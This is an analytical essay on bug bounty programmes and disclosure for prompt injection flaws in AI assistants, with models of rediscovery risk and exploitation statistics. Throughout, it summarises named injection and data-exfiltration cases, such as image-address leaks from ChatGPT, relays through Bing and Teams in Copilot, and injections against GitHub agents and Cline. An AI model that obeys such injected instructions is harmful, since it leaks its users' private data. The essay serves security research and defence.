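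The exclusion was partial. In March 2026, *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quoted Google's page as inviting reports if a user had turned off automatic execution of commands and the agent ran one anyway. Google presented that control to users as firm. It listed attacks on the default setting, under which the model decides whether a command is safe, as known issues.

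The list let users read about risks that many vendors never publish, and it saved Google from paying repeatedly for the same leak. But it gave researchers no financial reason to look for other ways to steal data from Antigravity while Google was preparing its fixes, when new variants would have been most useful for testing those fixes. Microsoft's exclusion of categories that await broad mitigations has the same drawback. A researcher who finds such a variant loses no money by publishing it at once, and so has less incentive to disclose it privately.

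### More reports than staff can check

A programme also needs enough people to read the reports, and in 2026 many programmes didn't have them. Rice writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that HackerOne, the large bounty platform he co-founded, received 46,947 reports in March 2026, a record and 76 per cent more than a year earlier. About a quarter were valid, much the same share as before, so HackerOne received roughly 5,000 more valid reports than in March 2025 and 15,000 more invalid ones.

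These figures cover every kind of software flaw. Reports about AI had been growing even faster, from a smaller base. According to SecurityBrief, HackerOne's 2025 report recorded a 210 per cent rise in reports of AI vulnerabilities and a 540 per cent rise for prompt injection. HackerOne's customers paid more than $2.1 million for reports of AI flaws. The increases are in researchers' reports, so they aren't evidence of a similar rise in crime.

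Much of the increase comes from researchers who use AI to find flaws or write reports. The software company Elastic used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year and saw a sharp rise in AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports they close without action, so Elastic has built an AI agent to do some of the checking.

Splunk lists three programmes that closed or stopped paying after struggling with large numbers of poor or automated reports. The open-source project curl ended its paid bounty, Superthread closed its programme, and Winston AI temporarily shut its public bounty. On 1 October, Google suspended new reports to its bounty for open-source software until 2027. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company as blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not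 valid".

Google's suspension affects prompt injection only slightly. The suspended programme covered the settings of Google's projects on GitHub, including automated workflows like the one in which Aikido found the Gemini CLI flaw. But Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain, and it directs reports of flaws closely tied to its AI products to its separate AI programme, which remains open.

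The platforms appear to be adapting. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that HackerOne had its busiest quarter ever between July and September 2026, but that the share of useful reports was rising. Fixing the flaws is a bigger problem. HackerOne (2026) found that organisations fixed critical flaws 61 per cent faster than two years earlier, while the backlog of valid, unfixed findings grew by 131 per cent. HackerOne sells services for managing such backlogs, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them.

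An injection report is especially easy to overlook among so many others. It often consists of ordinary-looking text and a claim about what a model did with it, and a worthless AI-written report looks the same. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to set up accounts and run the attack several times. Bugcrowd closed PromptArmor's valid report on OpenAI's log viewer in December 2025, even before the record volumes of 2026.

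### What the money buys

Bounties bring vendors reports of flaws they might otherwise have missed. OpenAI's security programme rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities of all kinds between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in AI products by October 2025. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research that found bounties increase the number of reported flaws, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work.

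The rules can also change how a vendor treats a type of report. In 2023, OpenAI rejected Rehberger's report of the image leak, but a similar leak of a user's conversation would probably qualify for a reward under the 2026 rules. A researcher who reports such a leak can now cite a published category if a reviewer wants to close the report.

The main evidence that bounties buy single exploits is what the programmes refuse. They pay for a complete chain that harms someone, and the vendor can end that harm by breaking one link. Microsoft even offers more for a relay than for the leak it makes possible. Researchers found relays through Teams and then Bing, and Microsoft had to deal with Bing twice. The rules gave nobody a reason to do anything else, but there is no proof that bounties led researchers to relays, since Aim Labs, Varonis and Cato all had commercial reasons to publish impressive attacks.

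This criticism is fair, but it applies less to some fixes than others. A report about one image address can lead a vendor to restrict all addresses, as OpenAI eventually did. The broader fix depends on the vendor's engineers, because the researcher gets the same bounty either way.

Vendors could pay extra for a variant that defeats a recent fix, and keep paying something for new attacks in a category they already know about. They can also offer money for attacks on a particular defence and count the attempts that fail. Microsoft gave bonuses for prompt injection at its 2025 hacking event, but only for flaws that already met its ordinary severity rules. The one-week bounty that Gray Swan ran for Anthropic went further, because it produced an attack success rate for each model. Anthropic could use that rate to judge whether a new model resisted attacks better, which it could not have done from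 any number of individual bug reports.

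## Whether disclosure and patching shorten the time criminals have

Fixing a prompt injection flaw reduces the time criminals have to attack only if one of them would have found and used that flaw, and could not easily have switched to another. A vendor that pays for a report of a flaw and fixes it can check that the attack no longer works, but nobody can observe what criminals would have done without the fix. Any estimate has to rely on how often different people find the same flaw, how many other flaws remain, and how often criminals use flaws at all.

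### The older debate about ordinary software

Security specialists argued about this long before prompt injection had a name. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared what happens when a researcher reports a flaw with what happens when the researcher keeps quiet. After a report, the vendor publishes a fix, and criminals attack everyone who has not installed it. Call the harm from those attacks C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet and a criminal finds the flaw, there is first a period of secret use, which does harm C_priv, and then the flaw becomes public anyway. If nobody else ever finds it, there is no harm. Reporting therefore reduces the expected harm only if

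p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub,

where p is the probability that a criminal would have found the flaw. If secret use does half as much harm as the attacks after publication, p has to be more than two thirds.

Rescorla then looked for signs that researchers were using up the supply of flaws, which would make two people more likely to find the same one. In a database of 1,391 flaws with known dates of introduction, the rate of new discoveries fell significantly for flaws introduced in 1999, but not for those from 1997, 1998 or 2000. Even on the estimate most favourable to the researchers, flaws had a half-life of about two and a half years. The supply is so large that a criminal is unlikely to find the same flaw as a researcher. Rescorla concluded that there was only weak evidence that looking for flaws was worthwhile. Ozment (2005) replied with two results in favour of looking for them, though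 neither was conclusive.

Rescorla's argument applies to some AI products much more than others. It depends on C_pub being large, which it is because users are slow to install fixes. When OpenAI or Microsoft fixes a flaw on its own servers before anyone publishes it, users have nothing to install, so reporting is worthwhile even if p is small. Rescorla allowed for this, noting that automatic patching and fixes released without disclosure would change the result. His argument applies more to agents on GitHub, where each project has to update its own copy. Even after a server-side fix, publication can do some harm if the fix was inadequate, as Microsoft's may have been for Copilot's Bing relay.

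Rescorla also exempted research into new classes of vulnerability, limiting the argument to the routine publication of further examples of known classes. The exemption covers the first demonstrations of indirect prompt injection, but not the many later image leaks unless they led to a broader fix.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies in 2017 tried to measure rediscovery, which is when someone independently finds a flaw that others already know about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), used records of more than 200 exploits from a private group that had kept many of them secret. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the collection. The figure was 0.87 per cent for a typical 90 days and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. An exploit stayed usable for 6.9 years on average.

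Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead counted flaws that at least two separate parties had reported to the same software maker.

| Software | Period | Flaws studied | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

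The 12.7 per cent is a share of all the flaws, not a yearly rate, so it does not directly contradict RAND's figure. The two studies also looked at different kinds of flaw. RAND's came from specialists who wanted exploits for private use, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws than public researchers do, with different methods. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that RAND's sample is small and possibly unusual, and that it measures how often a flaw becomes public. A criminal who found one of the flaws and kept it secret would not appear in the data. The same is true of the data on duplicate reports, so both studies may understate rediscovery by criminals.

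There seems to be no comparable estimate for prompt injection, but independent discoveries are common in the cases. Samoilenko and Rehberger found ChatGPT's image leak within weeks of each other. Guan and Aikido both found the flaw in GitHub agents, three researchers found the settings flaw in GitHub Copilot, and OpenAI had already identified the problem behind Check Point's DNS leak. This suggests a higher rate than RAND's. However, researchers tend to mention independent discovery only when it happened, and all the known discoverers were researchers or vendors.

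AI tools are making rediscovery more common in ordinary software. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, reported in April that independent groups using language models were sending in the same flaws during the embargo, the period when a reported flaw is still confidential. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once. In the most worrying example, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported a flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in October 2026, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended.

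Some maintainers have concluded that confidentiality is now pointless for flaws that a language model can find. Bagnall's reason for still coordinating at least the fixes is that language models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit. If several suppliers distribute the same software, the first to release a fix exposes the others' customers.

### The risk while a vendor works on a fix

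A simple model shows how much the rediscovery rate matters. Suppose that other people find a reported flaw at random, at a steady average rate r, and that the report-to-fix time is T. The chance that at least one of them finds it before the fix is

1 − e^(−rT).

OpenAI took 81 days to fix ZombieAgent. If other people find such a flaw at a rate of 0.1 times a year, somewhat above RAND's rate, the expected number of finds in those 81 days is 0.1 × 81/365, or 0.022, and the chance of at least one is about 2 per cent. At one find per 100 days, the expected number is 0.81 and the chance is about 56 per cent.

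| Report-to-fix time | 0.1 finds a year | One find per 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.1% | 4% |
| 40 days | 1% | 33% |
| 81 days | 2% | 56% |
| 240 days | 6% | 91% |

Halving the 81 days would reduce the risk by only about one percentage point at the lower rate, but by more than 20 points at the higher rate. At the higher rate, a delay of eight months, such as Microsoft's over CoSnitch, makes it very likely that someone else will find the flaw in the meantime.

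Disclosure helps most when somebody else would probably have found the flaw eventually, but not in the next few weeks. Suppose that without the researcher's report the flaw would have stayed open for two years, and that with it the vendor fixes the flaw after 81 days. If other people find the flaw at a rate of 0.1 finds a year, the fix lowers the chance that one of them finds it while it is open from 18 per cent to 2. The gain is small because a flaw that nobody else would have found did not need fixing urgently. At one find a year, the chance falls from 86 per cent to 20, and at one find per 100 days it falls from almost 100 per cent to 56.

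The model depends on several assumptions:

- **Every finder counts equally.** Most people who find a flaw may be researchers. If one in ten is a criminal, a rate of one find per 100 days gives only an 8 per cent chance that a criminal finds the flaw within 81 days.
- **The rate is steady.** Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Only 10 of Chrome's 195 came after six months. If prompt injection follows the same pattern, the first weeks are riskier than the model implies and the later months safer.
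- **Finders work independently.** Cline's attacker probably copied the exploit from Khan's public test, so the research itself may have raised the rate.
- **The danger starts with the report and ends with the fix.** A criminal may have found the flaw before the researcher did, and the first fix may not work, as with Comet.

Other people are most likely to rediscover a flaw soon after it is first found, which strengthens the case for fast fixes. Perplexity took two days and Google took four, so both avoided most of that period, although Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. A vendor that takes three months may be acting after most of the risk of rediscovery has passed, whether or not anyone used the flaw.

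### Other routes to the same data

Criminals do not need a particular flaw. They need one that works, so the number of alternatives matters as much as the rediscovery rate.

Suppose there are 20 equally findable ways to steal mail through Maria's assistant, and criminals find each at a rate of 0.1 a year. The total rate is then two a year, and the average wait for the first find is about 183 days. If the vendor closes one of the 20 routes, the total rate falls by 5 per cent, the average wait grows to 192 days, and the chance that criminals find at least one route within a year falls from 86 per cent to 85. Closing ten routes would double the average wait to a year.

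If all 20 routes need the same channel to send data out, such as an image loaded from an outside server, the vendor can stop all 20 at once by closing that channel.

The cases fall between these extremes. OpenAI's address rule of January 2026 greatly slowed every attack that sends data through a web address, however the attack gets in. But Cato found three ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot in one summer, so closing any one of them left an attacker with at least two more. Ablon and Bogart similarly write that disclosing a flaw in ordinary software may give consumers only modest protection if another is usually available.

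Assuming that all routes are equally easy to find probably understates how much fixes help. Herr and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of Chrome's rediscovered flaws had more than one duplicate report, as did around 30 per cent of those in Firefox and Android. They suggest that such flaws may be easier to find. If one route to Maria's mail accounted for half of all finds, closing it would halve the rate at which criminals find routes, and researchers would probably find it early too. If so, the first few fixes in a new product may do far more good than later ones.

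The model also treats the number of routes as fixed, but vendors keep adding more. ChatGPT gained memory, connected services and a tool for building agents between 2023 and 2026, and researchers found leaks through each. A vendor that closes two routes a year and opens three gives criminals more time overall, even if it fixes every reported flaw promptly. Rescorla's search for a declining discovery rate would be hard to repeat on a product that changes so quickly.

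### What "no known exploitation" proves

Researchers and vendors have reported no criminal use of most of these flaws. Whether this is a sign that disclosure and patching work depends on how often criminals exploit flaws in general.

Attackers exploit very few published flaws. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* from VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, counts 495 CVEs with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4 per cent of the number of CVEs published in the period, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. The percentage is not an exact share, because the 495 can include flaws published in earlier years. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives a more exact share for 2025, when attackers exploited 422 of more than 40,000 newly published flaws.

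The proportion of flaws that attackers exploit has fallen, but they could still be exploiting more flaws than before because the total has grown. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. Researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

If each of 50 disclosed prompt injection flaws had a 1.4 per cent chance of exploitation, the chance that criminals used none of them would be about 49 per cent (0.986 to the power of 50). Criminals could therefore easily leave all 50 unused even if they treat prompt injection like any other flaw and AI vendors protect their users no better than other software makers do. More than 200 flaws would have to go unused to make that explanation unlikely, because the chance of that happening would be below 5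 per cent.

ChatGPT and Copilot are not typical products, though, and the share of their flaws that criminals exploit could be higher or lower than average. They hold private data about many people, so criminals have more reason to attack them than an obscure program with a CVE. If the true rate for such products were 10 per cent, the chance of no exploitation among 50 flaws would be only 0.5 per cent, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for finding none.

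Many attacks on ordinary software come after disclosure, against people who have not installed the fix. Lbath and colleagues examined the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cyber security agency. Of the flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, between 24 and 30 per cent each year were listed on or before the day of the record. Criminals cannot use a ChatGPT flaw after a complete server-side fix, so only these earlier attacks make a fair comparison. Thirty per cent of VulnCheck's 1.4 per cent exploitation rate is about 0.4 per cent, and at that rate there is about an 80 per cent chance that none of 50 flaws would show exploitation. This estimate is rough because the two catalogues differ, but it shows that the lack of recorded exploitation can prove little about patched cloud products.

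VulnCheck and CISA also count only flaws that have a CVE, so both would miss attacks on the AI flaws that vendors fixed without one.

### What attackers have used so far

In April 2026, SecurityWeek reported Google's finding that malicious prompt injections were increasing but remained unsophisticated. Many of the indirect injections Google found were harmless. This fits an early stage of criminal interest better than a mature trade or no interest at all.

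In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were planting links that pre-fill prompts in people's AI assistants. Tenable and Varonis had already described this entry path. The companies may have learned it from published research, but links that fill in a prompt are an ordinary feature, and a marketing department could think of misusing them on its own. The technique costs almost nothing. It also works without the user's data leaving the assistant, so fixes that block data from leaving would not stop it.

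Other evidence comes from public software projects, where outsiders can see attempted attacks. Microsoft found prompt injections aimed at GitHub agents, and an unknown attacker used a prompt injection against Cline.

Measurements from later in 2026 show attackers taking more interest in AI products generally. VulnCheck lists model-building tools, AI gateways, agents and workflow automation among the products that attackers exploited in the first half of the year. These attacks did not necessarily involve prompt injection, since an attacker can break into a gateway without deceiving a model, but they do show that some criminals look for flaws in AI products and exploit them.

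One apparent case of theft from ChatGPT is weak evidence of criminal use. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, states that data theft had occurred before OpenAI's fix, but names no victim or attacker. Its explanation refers to an article about Radware's discovery. Radware's attacks, as described, were demonstrations, but the entry seems to treat them as harm that had already happened. Anyone who counts incidents from such databases should check for this mistake, which would make criminal use look more common than it is.

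### Three explanations for the low numbers

Patching could explain why known exploitation is rare. Criminals may have wanted to use a flaw like EchoLeak but lost the chance because Aim Labs found it and Microsoft fixed it first. This is plausible for products with server-side fixes, where flaws were usually published after they were fixed.

Patching does not explain why flaws that stayed open have no known victims either. Adversa published the Grok leak while it still worked, and Devin's flaws had no known fix four months after Rehberger's report. If patching were the main obstacle, criminals should have turned to flaws like these. They may have ignored them because the products have fewer users or because the published accounts left out the payload. There may also be victims nobody has found, since few people have looked. Still, the open flaws suggest that patching is not the whole explanation.

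Criminals may also have easier ways to steal. Lbath and colleagues cite a report by the telecoms company Verizon that organisations had fully repaired only 26 per cent of known exploited flaws in 2025. An attacker who already has a reliable exploit for an unrepaired flaw has little reason to spend days trying to make a model reveal someone's email. The same attacker might switch to prompt injection if companies patched ordinary software faster, or if AI agents gained access to more money and more passwords. In that case, the current rarity of criminal prompt injection attacks would be a poor guide to how common they will become.

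Criminals may be using prompt injection without anyone noticing. Victims of ShadowLeak or EchoLeak would have seen little or nothing. Even on ordinary computers, where investigators have more to examine, attacks on flaws unknown to the vendor went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, according to a finding cited by Lbath and colleagues. When vendors report no evidence of exploitation, few explain how thoroughly they searched their records.

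The availability of easier crimes seems the best of the three explanations for the lack of large-scale theft, because it also explains why criminals left some flaws alone before they were patched. Victims would probably have brought a mass campaign to light, but not a few careful thefts from chosen targets, so there is a serious possibility that such thefts went undetected. Patching has probably prevented some attacks, but the record does not show how many.

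Lbath and colleagues find that attacks on ordinary software have not started coming noticeably sooner after disclosure. They likewise can't tell whether this is because defenders are coping or because attackers have not yet made much use of the new tools.

Better data could separate the explanations:

| Measurement | If patching is the main reason | If criminals prefer cheaper crimes | If detection is poor |
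|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to use a route after its fix | Many | Few | Unclear without better monitoring |
| Use of published flaws that remain open | Common | Rare | Common, but seldom noticed |
| Vendors' searches of old logs for a newly reported attack | Some attempts, mostly cut short by the fix | Almost nothing | Thefts that nobody had noticed |
| Use of fake passwords planted in test mailboxes | Mostly where the assistant has open flaws | Rare everywhere | More common than reported thefts suggest |

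Vendors that have kept their logs could search them now for attacks made before a fix. OpenAI, for example, could check requests made before it fixed ZombieAgent for the attack's long series of nearly identical addresses. If vendors published the results and how far back they searched, readers would know what "no evidence of exploitation" means.

Fake passwords can reveal thefts even when attackers use methods that researchers haven't found, such as an unknown exit channel. A researcher could connect mailboxes to several assistants, put a different fake password in each, and wait for someone to try one. Nobody has an honest reason to use these passwords, so a login attempt would reveal a theft. The mailboxes would have to receive ordinary outside mail, and an assistant would have to read it regularly, or attackers would have no way in.

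Bounty programmes could also supply the missing rediscovery rate, because they already have to identify duplicate reports. If OpenAI, Google and Microsoft published how many valid prompt injection reports were duplicates and how many days apart the matching reports arrived, the rate in the model would no longer be a guess. It would still describe researchers rather than criminals, but it would show whether 81 days is a safe time to leave such a flaw open.
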